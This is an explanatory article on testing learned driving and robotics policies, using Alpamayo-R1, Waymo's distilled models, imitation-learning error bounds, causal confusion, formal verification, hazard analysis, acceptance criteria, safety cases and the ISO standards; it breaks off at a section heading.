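$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \tfrac{\Delta t}{2}\,(v_i\cos\theta_i + v_{i+1}\cos\theta_{i+1})$$

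and $y$ in the same way with sines. Take a car at 40 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second each second while it turns on a radius of 50 metres. After one step it is travelling at 10.5 metres per second, has turned by 1.2 degrees, and is 1.08 metres further forward and one centimetre to the side.

NVIDIA's researchers first trained the network on positions, but noise in the recorded positions often made training worse. Training on accelerations and curvatures instead gave better closed-loop driving. The vehicle model also rules out impossible paths, such as sliding sideways into a parking space. However, it does not represent the tyres or road surface, so on ice it would still turn a hard braking command into a short stop that the real car could not make.

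### Training Alpamayo-R1

The backbone had already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes. NVIDIA then trained the driving model in three stages.

In the first, the model learned to predict motion from recordings in a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. As in π0.7, the backbone learned to predict discrete tokens, while the action expert learned through flow matching. Each trajectory was represented by 128 tokens.

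The second stage used 700,000 video segments with written chains of causation. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the chains, and people wrote or checked about a tenth. A chain could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the network would not learn to cite events it could not yet have observed.

The third stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which Tang and colleagues had to modify for their planner. The rewards covered the quality of the explanation, its agreement with the planned motion, and the trajectory itself, with penalties for collisions and jerky movement. Training with this combination reduced close encounters on the test data from 6.9% to 3.7%. These rewards do not establish whether the written reasoning causes the motion.

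### What the reported gains compare

NVIDIA's three main results are all comparisons with a baseline model that it fine-tuned on the same driving clips to output a trajectory without an explanation.

| Reported gain | Baseline | Alpamayo-R1 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% better planning | 0.994 m error | 0.868 m error | Open loop, difficult recorded scenes, route given |
| 35% fewer off-road events | 17% ± 3 of scenes | 11% ± 2 | Closed loop, 75 simulated scenes, no route |
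| 25% fewer close encounters | 4% ± 3 of scenes | 3% ± 2 | Same simulated scenes |

The planning error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted trajectories, although a car can follow only one. The gain was 12% on the difficult scenes and about 5% on more ordinary ones. NVIDIA also trained a model to output short labels such as "gentle decelerate" without giving reasons. Its error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres, so about half of the 12% gain came from naming the manoeuvre.

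The evidence for fewer off-road events is stronger than the evidence for fewer close encounters. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3% of the 75 scenes, or from three scenes to about two, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. When the researchers counted only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, the distance between events barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. Other road users in these simulations followed recorded paths and could not react to the car. NVIDIA reports that a test vehicle drove through complex city traffic without human intervention, which shows that the system can run on the road but does not establish how often it fails.

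The action expert, which uses flow matching, had a planning error of 0.64 metres, compared with 0.68 metres for a model of the same size that compressed each trajectory into six learned tokens. It also raised the share of trajectories with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. Six tokens are very few for a six-second path, and the compression may account for part of the roughness, so the result may not hold with more tokens.

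### 99 milliseconds and four seconds

NVIDIA reports that the model takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card. Encoding the images and processing the inputs took 20 milliseconds, writing 40 tokens of explanation took 70, and generating the trajectory in five denoising steps took 9. The total would have been 312 milliseconds if the model had generated the motion as tokens. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres in 99 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 312.

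Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, timed the version that NVIDIA released. On a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer, generating one trajectory took about four seconds, during which the same car would travel 44 metres. The two measurements are compatible. Jeon and colleagues used sixteen images from four cameras and ten denoising steps, and their machine generated about 10 tokens per second, against about 570 in NVIDIA's test. Latency depends on the network, the settings and the computer, so a carmaker has to measure it on the car's own computer.

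Longer explanations also take more time to generate. Jeon and colleagues saw explanations of 11 to 20 tokens in practice, but the released software allows up to 256. At the speed of NVIDIA's test, 256 tokens would take about 450 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels five metres. A timing test should therefore cover the slowest case, and an engineer who lowers the limit has to check that the car doesn't drive worse.

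Outside researchers have found ways to speed up the released models. Jeon and colleagues generated six trajectories from a single explanation, instead of one explanation for each, and removed unnecessary copying in memory. This cut the time for six trajectories from 13.33 to 4.10 seconds. Open-loop error rose slightly, from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, but the model did not perform worse in simulation. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, removed 39% of the parameters of the later Alpamayo 1.5 and made it 1.37 times as fast. They found that the explanation and the trajectory depend on partly different parts of the backbone. Pruning to preserve only the text made the driving worse, and pruning to preserve only the driving corrupted the text. A compressed model may still produce convincing explanations when its driving has become worse, so it needs the full set of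 driving tests again.

### Waymo's fast and slow networks

Jeon and colleagues point out that a VLA too slow to steer can still be useful alongside a faster network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system that also pairs a fast network with a slower one. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and supports quick reactions. A slower VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, but the lane beside it may be clear. A network that looks only for free space could drive past, while the VLM can supply a signal to turn round or take another route. The World Decoder uses the output of both to forecast other road users' movements and generate the car's trajectory, which a separate validation layer then checks on board.

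The full models are too large to run in a car. Waymo first adapts its foundation model into three large teacher models, which drive, simulate traffic and judge how well the car drove. It then distils each teacher into a smaller student, which generally means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student driver runs in the car, and the other two students make it practical to simulate and assess hundreds of millions of miles.

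Waymo says that distillation retains the teachers' superior performance, but its post gives no measurements of this. Rare scenes are the obvious concern, because if burning vehicles make up one training example in a million, a student could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average error. Test results for the teacher therefore cannot replace tests of the student.

The driving model, the simulator and the judging model share a foundation model, so they can also share its errors. If the foundation model represents the low, empty bed of a car trailer poorly, the driving model might steer into one, the simulator might seldom produce one, and the judging model might not flag the mistake. Waymo needs some evidence from outside these models, such as physical tests and reports of real collisions, to find such errors.

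### Choices that affect later tests

With discrete tokens, an engineer can calculate the probability the network gives to any particular sequence. Flow matching produces smoother and faster motion, but in its usual form it provides only samples, not their probabilities. To estimate how often the gripper would hit the bottle, an engineer has to draw many action chunks and count the collisions, and a small sample can miss a rare one, as with MotionLM's rollouts. Tokens do not remove this work entirely, because many different sequences can end in the same collision.

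The random starting noise can also make failures harder to reproduce. If engineers rerun a scene with new noise, the car may pass on the other side of an obstacle and the failure may disappear. Logging the original noise lets them repeat the failure. A test programme should also run each important scene with many noise samples, because success with one doesn't show that the model will succeed with others.

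Designers can also keep some of the intermediate outputs that engineers lose when one network learns the whole task. Waymo's networks exchange learned vectors, but they also produce explicit objects and road features that engineers can inspect after a failure. Designers who compress the images have to check what the compression leaves out. In NVIDIA's experiments, one encoder reduced each image from 160 tokens to 8, and the open-loop error fell by 2%. That average could hide cases where the compression loses information about a distant child, so the compressed version needs tests with small and partly hidden people.

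If the model runs in the cloud, its supplier can change it between tests. Physical Intelligence presents rapid model updates as an advantage of its service. An operator that has finished its safety tests would need to treat each update as a new policy, and either keep using the tested version or repeat the tests before its robots switch.

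## Why accurate prediction does not establish safe behaviour

A model can become much better at predicting recorded driving while becoming worse at driving. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) gave a camera-based planner called LTFv6 extra training on recorded human driving. Its average prediction error over the next three seconds fell from 4.34 to 0.60 metres. But when it drove 441 other scenes in a simulator, its score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%, and at-fault collisions rose from 10% to 26% of scenes. The score rewards progress and is zero for a failed scene. A second planner, VaVAM, improved at both prediction and driving after the same training, so better prediction can accompany either better or worse driving. Several separate mechanisms can prevent better prediction from improving driving, and each needs its own kind of test.

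### Errors that compound

Expert recordings mostly show a car that is in the right place. If a policy steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the kerb, the next camera image is a little less like anything in its training data, so its next action is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. It follows in three steps:

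1. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. Over $T$ steps, the chance that it leaves the expert's path at all is at most $T\varepsilon$.
2. After leaving the path, it may face situations that the recordings never covered. In the worst case all its later actions are wrong too, which makes at most $T$ mistakes in one run.
3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$.

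With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 80$, which is eight seconds at ten decisions per second, the chance of a first mistake is at most 8%. That mistake can lead to mistakes on up to 80 steps, so the bound on the expected number of mistakes is 6.4. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.08. Doubling the length of the drive would double that number to 0.16 but quadruple the bound to 25.6.

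The bound is somewhat loose, because a mistake in step 60 can spoil only the 21 steps from there to the end. Counting only the steps left when each mistake occurs lowers it to about 3.2. Ross and colleagues cite a problem that comes close to this, in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs and makes about 3.1 mistakes with the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$.

The extra loss grows much more slowly when mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose that any single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss if an expert takes over afterwards. The policy's extra loss is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, or 0.24 for $u = 3$. A small drift within a lane is usually repairable in this sense, unlike a late reaction to a pedestrian. This better bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be the error rate in situations that the policy itself gets into, which cannot be measured from recordings of an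 expert.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth if the network is trained with the log loss (the usual loss for predicting tokens) and uses the same parameters at every time step. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the network can represent the expert exactly. Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and the paper shows that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for such experts. The network also can't represent a driver exactly when the driver reacted to something the cameras missed.

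Steering and braking are also continuous, so a policy is always slightly wrong and counting its mistakes makes little sense. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. In the paper's construction, the demonstrations fit two different machines, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Applying no control would be safe on both, but it would not imitate the expert. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually beat every learned policy. The worst case does not apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path, and policies that output action chunks or use diffusion can also avoid it.

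The reason action chunks help is not fully settled. One common explanation is that a chunk keeps the movement consistent, as with the gripper that has to pass a bottle on one side. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Computing a new action at every step from an old observation worked as well as executing whole chunks. The human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what had been visible ten steps earlier. However, the policies rarely had to choose between two distinct routes, so consistency may still matter when two routes are possible, as with the bottle.

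### Training on the policy's own mistakes

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the policy drives and an expert provides the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In current work the expert is usually a program with access to the simulator's map and the exact positions of other vehicles.

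Training a model on its own driving can bring large gains. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), more expert recordings raised a planner's score from 60.67 to 60.79, while five rounds of training on corrected versions of its own drives raised it to 83.52. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and counted failures in 433 simulated scenes. The model had 91 failures after training on human recordings, and closed-loop training reduced that to 35. The researchers chose their settings using these same scenes, which probably makes the result look better than it is, but the policy also came third in a competition with hidden test scenes.

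Among those failures, scenes in which the car left the road or its route fell from 56 to 16, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. This is expected because the training corrected the car's path but never taught it to slow down. Closed-loop training corrects the errors that its labels address, so an engineer should check each type of failure separately rather than rely on the total.

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, varied how often a model replans. Each new plan starts from wherever the previous one left the car, so frequent replanning gives the model's errors more chances to feed back. These are its collision rates over six seconds at a dense intersection in Frankfurt:

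| Time between plans | Trained in open loop | Trained partly in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 3 s | 2.07% | 1.31% |
| 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 14.04% | 5.81% |

The two models look almost equally safe when each makes a single plan for the whole six seconds, which is close to what an open-loop test measures. On another dataset, nuScenes, closed-loop training cut the collision rate from 2.74% to 2.00% at one plan per second but did not change the average distance from the recorded path, so a test that measured only distance would have missed the improvement.

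### Conditions that differ from training

A policy can also meet unfamiliar situations without making any mistake first, which is the simplest form of distribution shift. VaVAM had learned to plan from two datasets in which fewer than 1% of scenes exceeded 50 km/h, and Da Col and colleagues tested it on a set in which 22% did. The model does not receive the car's speed as an input, and on fast roads it planned as if the car were travelling more slowly. These plans required impossible braking, and when the simulator's controller tried to follow them, the car swerved off the road. When the researchers limited the controller to forces that tyres can supply, the score of their improved VaVAM rose from 37.1% to 50.6%, although the plans were just as wrong as before.

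The Lao Siji team saw a similar problem when they passed their model's raw plans to the controller, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. Testing the plan alone is therefore incomplete, because the same plan can lead to a mild slowdown or a spin depending on the software that carries it out.

Dangerous moments are one kind of unfamiliar condition. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) measures time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed course or speed. It was much shorter when a driving model called SimLingo drove than in the model's training data, so the model was getting into close encounters that the data had hardly covered.

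*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained by imitation that followed a car as it started to brake, kept its plan pointing straight ahead and ran into it. Good drivers leave enough room, so their recordings contain few examples of the last seconds before such a crash. A version of the policy trained through self-play, in which copies of a policy share the road and learn from the results, slowed down and then went round the stopped car. Across the whole test, the average collision speed was 19 km/h for the imitation policy and 7 km/h for the self-play version. The self-play version's collisions were therefore less severe, but these speeds don't show how often either policy crashed.

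### Other people respond to the car

Suppose a human driver travelling at 10 metres per second wants to merge 12 metres ahead of a van travelling at 14. She signals for three seconds, the van's driver slows by 2 metres per second each second, and the gap shrinks to 8 metres before their speeds match. A model trained on recordings of many such merges will correctly predict that vans slow down. If a planner relies on this forecast and pulls out without signalling, the van may keep its speed and reach the car's bumper after three seconds. Although the forecast was accurate for the recorded merges, it fails here because the planner left out the signal that the van drivers were responding to.

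Forecasting the same recordings more accurately does not help, because the signal plays the same role as the wave at the junction. The usual remedy is simulated traffic, but its quality matters. In the simplest version, other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. A merging planner can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to open in the replay, and a car that stops may be struck from behind because the replayed traffic does not react to it. For this reason, Da Col and colleagues count only front and side impacts as the policy's fault.

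Yadav and Meisen trained their model separately with replayed traffic, with simulated drivers who react, and with an equal mixture of the two. Training with reactive traffic led to over 23% fewer collisions than training with replay in the first second of driving. In the last two of the six seconds, replay training did better, especially when the model replanned most often. The researchers suspect that the simulated drivers become passive or drift over time, which makes them too easy to drive among. At one plan per second, the collision rates over all six seconds were 2.24% for replay, 2.10% for reactive traffic and 2.00% for the mixture, with margins of about 0.16, so the ranking is tentative. All the tests used replayed traffic, which made the comparison fair but did not show how any of the three trained models would cope with drivers who respond to them.

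### One recording, many possible futures

A forecaster can miss an event that could kill someone, and the omission will hardly affect its average error. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one of every 200 drives past a row of parked cars, and that a forecaster never predicts this. It will be wrong in about five of 1,000 recordings. If its error is three metres larger in each of those, its average error rises by 1.5 centimetres. NVIDIA reported a gain more than eight times that size for Alpamayo-R1 on difficult scenes. Because a recording contains only what happened, a planner that drives past at 40 km/h appears to act correctly in the other 995.

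Models that output several possible futures avoid the averaging that sent the gripper into the bottle. Engineers can sample more of these futures or use conformal prediction, which widens a forecast until it covers a chosen share of outcomes. But later training has to preserve the variety of futures the model predicts.

Yadav and Meisen found that more accurate prediction may not mean fewer collisions. Their model predicts several possible futures for the car it controls. They tried two variants of closed-loop training, both of which let the car drift before correcting the model. The first corrected whichever predicted future was closest to the recording, while the second corrected only the future whose execution had caused the drift. When replanning twice a second, the first variant's closest future was 2.35 metres from the recorded path on average, against 1.39 metres for the second. Yet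 the first variant had fewer collisions when replanning every two seconds. Choosing between them by that collision rate alone would therefore favour the variant with the poorer set of predicted futures.

Better evidence comes from scenes that begin the same way but end differently. A tester can keep the street, the parked cars and the first two seconds fixed, then have a pedestrian wait in one run and step out in another. The car has to behave acceptably during those two seconds, when it cannot yet know what the pedestrian will do.

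### Cues that do not cause the action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a policy that learns from video in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts braking very well, since a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking in the next frame.

Suppose an hour of driving video has ten frames per second and 60 episodes of braking. A dashboard light in the video turns on one frame after the driver presses the brake and off one frame after the driver releases it. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong for one frame at the start and one at the end of each episode, or 120 of 36,000 frames, which makes it 99.7% accurate. When it drives the car, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until something else presses the pedal. Testing it on new recordings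 of human drivers would not expose the fault, because the light works the same way in them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* calls this causal misidentification, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that more data can even make the resulting policy worse.

Most cars keep the dashboard out of the camera's view, but the car's own recent motion can have the same effect. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses the inertia problem. A car that is stopped in one frame is nearly always stopped in the next, so a policy can learn to keep the car stopped because it is already stopped, even when the light turns green.

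*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) points out that covering the dashboard light would greatly improve the braking policy. Speed can also serve as a shortcut, but a driver needs it, and a policy without it can swerve on fast roads, as VaVAM did. Developers therefore cannot simply remove every input that correlates with the action. Closed-loop training is often the better remedy, because a policy that waits for the brake light will crash in the simulator and be corrected.

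To look for such cues, a tester can remove one thing at a time from a scene and compare the plans:

1. Have people mark which agents should affect the car's next few seconds. A car parked in a side street behind it should not, while one following closely might.
2. Delete an irrelevant agent, keep the model's random starting noise the same, and measure how far the plan moves. Compare this with how far it moves when only the noise changes.
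3. Delete the pedestrian for whom the car was braking. If it still brakes just as hard, something else was responsible.
4. Let the car drive on in the edited scenes, because a change of a few centimetres may fade away or grow.

Removing an agent from the input takes one line of code if the forecaster works from a list of agents. With a camera-driven model, the tester has to edit the images, and the model may react to traces of the editing. A useful control is to run the images through the same software without removing anything.

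### No complete specification to prove

It would be simpler to prove that a network is safe than to hunt for its failures. Formal verification does offer proofs. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, a verifier tries to establish that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

This covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing can. Consider a tiny network that sets the braking from the speed $v$ and the distance $d$ to an obstacle:

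$$b = \max(0,\ 2v - d) - \max(0,\ v - 10)$$

We want to prove that $b$ is at least 2.5 for all speeds from 11 to 12 metres per second and all distances from 16 to 18 metres. Over these ranges the first term lies between 4 and 8 and the second between 1 and 2, which proves only that $b$ is at least $4 - 2 = 2$. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest speed in one term with the highest speed in the other. If the verifier splits the speeds at 11.5, $b$ is at least $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$ in the lower half and at least $5 - 2 = 3$ in the upper half, which completes the proof.

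Each split creates more cases, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. A standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks have five inputs and 300 hidden units each, and verifiers can prove statements about which manoeuvre the networks will advise in a given range of positions and speeds. Newer verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove a much weaker property, that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular image will alter its label. The two planners in Da Col and colleagues' study have 62 and 356 million parameters, and the VLAs used for comparison have 5 to 10 billion.

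Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to define what to prove. An Alpamayo-R1 image of 448 by 280 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 376,320 numbers. Nobody can write down which combinations of those numbers show a child half hidden behind a van, so nobody can define the set $X$ for the requirement "brake for children". A set of tiny changes to one photograph is easy to define, but it does not include even the next frame from a moving car. Safety also depends on a sequence of actions and on how other people respond, so a proof would need a mathematical model of the street and would hold only to the extent that the model was accurate.

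The set $Y$ is no easier to define. "Never hit anything" is a clear requirement, but a car can meet it by staying parked. In one of the Lao Siji comparisons, the original openpilot had the best no-collision score of the seven models, but it often stopped and completed only 22% of its routes, the lowest share. A requirement to make progress would rule this out, but then someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, and the answer differs between an empty road and a school gate.

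Proofs are more useful for small parts with few inputs. Lao Siji has a hand-written rule that limits its speed based on the estimated position and speed of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in the 433 scenes. An engineer could prove that such a rule always leaves enough room to stop, given correct estimates and working brakes. The estimates come from the neural network, and their accuracy must still be tested.

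| Reason that prediction falls short | Test able to reveal it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Closed-loop runs at the replanning rate used on the real machine | Failures rise faster than the length of the run |
| Conditions differ from training | Closed-loop runs grouped by speed, weather, road type and closeness of traffic | Failures concentrate where training data was thin |
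| Others respond to the car | Closed-loop runs with reactive traffic, including drivers who refuse to give way | The plan works only if others yield |
| A recording shows one future | Scenes with the same beginning and different endings | The car has no safe response left when the rarer ending occurs |
| The policy relies on the wrong cue | Removal of one agent or input at a time, followed by closed-loop driving | Irrelevant changes move the plan, or relevant ones do not |
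| The specification is incomplete | Trials in the intended environment and monitoring after release | People come to harm, or the car gets stuck, although it meets every written requirement |

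## Stating the safety claim and the rules it must satisfy

A test result can support a safety claim only if somebody has stated the claim, including how much risk is acceptable. Engineers do this in four steps before testing starts:

1. Fix the ODD.
2. List the hazards, which are the situations in which the machine could hurt someone, with the possible causes of each.
3. Set acceptance criteria, which are limits on the remaining risk.
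4. Break the overall claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough to name the evidence that would support it.

They should finish the third step before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose a limit that the machine happens to meet.

### From the ODD to two worked hazards

An ODD must be specific enough to test whether the car has left it. "The mapped streets of one district, in daylight, without rain or snow, at up to 40 km/h" is specific enough, but "city streets in good weather" is too vague. The ODD also determines which hazards the team has to consider. Excluding streets with parked cars would remove the hidden pedestrian from those hazards, but the car would then have to recognise such streets and avoid them.

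Engineers use several methods to find hazards, because each method overlooks some. In failure modes and effects analysis, they work out what happens if each part fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harm, such as a collision, and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands. For the brakes, an analyst considers what happens if the planner gives no command, gives it too late, brakes needlessly or releases the brakes too soon. STPA suits learned planners because they can give a bad command while every part is working. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (CleanTechnica, 2026) that it uses all three methods.

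The table gives one entry from a hazard list for a car and one for a robot. The figures are illustrative.

| | Hidden pedestrian | Mug handover |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Street with parked cars on both sides, 40 km/h | Robot arm hands hot coffee to office workers |
| Trigger | A person steps out 18 metres ahead | A person touches the mug, then pulls her hand back |
| Dangerous behaviour | The car is going too fast to stop | The gripper opens while nobody is holding the mug |
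| Cause, with every part working | The planner learned from recordings that contain few such events | Cameras cannot show who is carrying the weight, and the arm is still executing an old action chunk |
| Harm | Serious injury or death | Scald |
| Requirement | At most 30 km/h beside parked cars, and braking within one second | The gripper opens only after a force sensor shows that the person is carrying most of the weight, and every mug has a lid |
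| How often the situation arises | Once in 10,000 km | In every handover |

The 30 km/h limit comes from the stopping distance. With reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, a car can stop within a distance $d$ from any speed up to

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

If the car takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within 18 metres from speeds up to 36 km/h, so a limit of 30 km/h leaves a margin of about four metres. But if the pedestrian steps out only 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 23 km/h or less. At 30 km/h, it would brake too late and hit her at 25 km/h. The requirement reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it, so the team also needs to set a limit on the remaining risk.

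In the handover, the network proposes when to open the gripper, but a simple rule based on the force sensor can overrule it. Engineers can test that rule separately, and the lid reduces the harm if the rule fails. The hazard arises in every handover, so even a low failure rate soon leads to an accident. An arm that makes 200 handovers a day and wrongly lets go once in 10,000 drops a mug every 50 days on average.

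### Kinds of acceptance criterion

"Safer than the average human driver" is the easiest criterion to explain, and a car that meets it should reduce the number of people hurt. Engineers can take the benchmark from crash statistics if they adjust it for the roads in the ODD. However, the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and total injuries can fall while one group is hurt more often. Suppose human drivers injure eight car occupants and two pedestrians over some distance, and automated cars injure four of each over the same distance. Total injuries fall by 20%, but injuries to pedestrians double. Deaths are also too rare for a developer to measure the rate before release. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, which is one per 300 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h.

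The UN rules and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act use a careful and competent driver as the standard instead. This excludes the drunk drivers, and a reviewer can apply it to a single event by asking what such a driver would have done. On the street with the parked cars, she would probably have slowed down. But crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so each manufacturer has to construct the comparison. Proposed UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires manufacturers to explain their approach but doesn't favor any particular one. They might use a model of a reference driver or a description of how a good driver behaves, so two manufacturers could end up with quite different standards.

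Absence of unreasonable risk is a broader standard. It covers hazards that human drivers do not have, such as a car that blocks a fire engine because it has lost contact with its remote support staff. It also allows evidence about how the developer works. But testers cannot measure it until someone decides which risks are unreasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the EU's 2022 rules and an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, then use human driving as the baseline. According to Connected Automated Driving, the new UN text also combines the two standards.

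A limit per hazard is the most useful kind for a test team. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how developers derive one under ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. They choose a benchmark, derive a limit on the harm from one hazard, and translate it into validation targets that a test can pass or fail. For the hidden pedestrian, the calculation could be

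$$r = e \times p_c \times p_i$$

where $r$ is the number of injuries per kilometre, $e$ the number of encounters per kilometre, $p_c$ the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, and $p_i$ the chance that a collision causes injury. Suppose the limit is one injury per 10 million kilometres, an encounter happens every 10,000 kilometres, and half of the collisions injure someone. Then $p_c$ can be at most 0.002, or one in 500. About 1,500 test encounters without a collision would support that figure with 95% confidence, provided they resemble encounters on the road. The limit can also show that a requirement is too weak. If more than one pedestrian in 500 steps out only 10 metres ahead, 30 km/h is too fast, however good the network is.

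The limits for separate hazards add up. Two hundred hazards, each limited to one injury per 100 million kilometres, would together allow one injury every 500,000 kilometres. A hazard that nobody listed has no limit. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes using both "global" criteria for the system as a whole and criteria for particular scenarios. Using both is better, because the global criteria limit the total risk and the scenario criteria protect groups such as pedestrians.

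### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A small part of one for the driverless car might look like this:

- 1 In its ODD, the car poses no unreasonable risk to people on or near the road.
    - 1.1 When someone steps out from between parked cars, the car hits them in at most one encounter in 500.
        - 1.1.1 The car keeps to 30 km/h beside parked cars. Evidence: a proof of the speed rule, and logs from test drives.
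        - 1.1.2 From 30 km/h, it stops within 15 metres if it starts braking within one second. Evidence: track tests with worn tyres and a full load.
        - 1.1.3 At most one person in 1,000 steps out closer than 15 metres. Evidence: a camera survey of the district.
        - 1.1.4 The car starts braking too late in at most one encounter in 1,000. Evidence: recordings of 4,000 pedestrians, in which it would have braked in time for 3,996.
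    - 1.2 If a sensor or computer fails, the car stops safely. Evidence: track tests in which engineers disconnect each one in turn.
    - 1.3 Staff find and deal with new hazards after release. Evidence: a monitoring plan, and a rehearsal of grounding the fleet.

The weakest part of the argument is 1.1.4. The claim is about people who step out from between parked cars, but the recordings are of pedestrians in general. Across all 4,000 encounters there were four late responses, which is exactly the limit of one in 1,000. A reviewer who asks for a breakdown finds that only 60 of the 4,000 involved people coming from between parked cars, and that three of the four late responses were among them. That is one in 20, or 50 times the limit. Even with no late responses, 60 encounters could not have ruled out a rate of nearly one in 20.

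To find such gaps, a reviewer can check whether each piece of evidence comes from the situations the claim covers, and look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. Here the developer needs more encounters of the kind the claim covers. Zoox stages some events on a closed course because they rarely appear in its driving logs and are hard to simulate accurately.

### What the standards require of a learned component

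ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, such as a damaged memory chip in the computer that runs the network. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid it. These ratings set the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Losing the brakes in a driverless car would rate D, which requires the strictest development methods and fault detection. For a learned component, the developer has to show that the computer and its software run the network correctly, but a network that runs correctly can still fail to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian.

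ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise without a fault, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger these hazards, such as low sun or a partly hidden person. It must then reduce the risk from the conditions it finds and argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough.

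ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the model, the selection and checking of training and test data, the causes of output errors, and monitoring after release. A team that followed it should have noticed earlier that its test data contained only 60 pedestrians of the relevant kind. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics the case must address and requires an assessment by someone independent of the system's developers, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

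The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete application, including the gripper, the mug and the people nearby. Functions that protect people, such as stopping or limiting speed, must reach a rated reliability, which is very difficult to demonstrate for a VLA. Integrators can let the learned policy choose the motion and assign the protective functions to a separate, conventional controller. A different standard, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, applies to a robot that hands out mugs in a home.

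Cutting the power stops a fixed arm, but a humanoid would fall, possibly onto the person taking the mug. A humanoid's balance control therefore has to keep working during an emergency stop, which makes it part of the safety system. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance actively.

### Who approves a machine, and on what evidence

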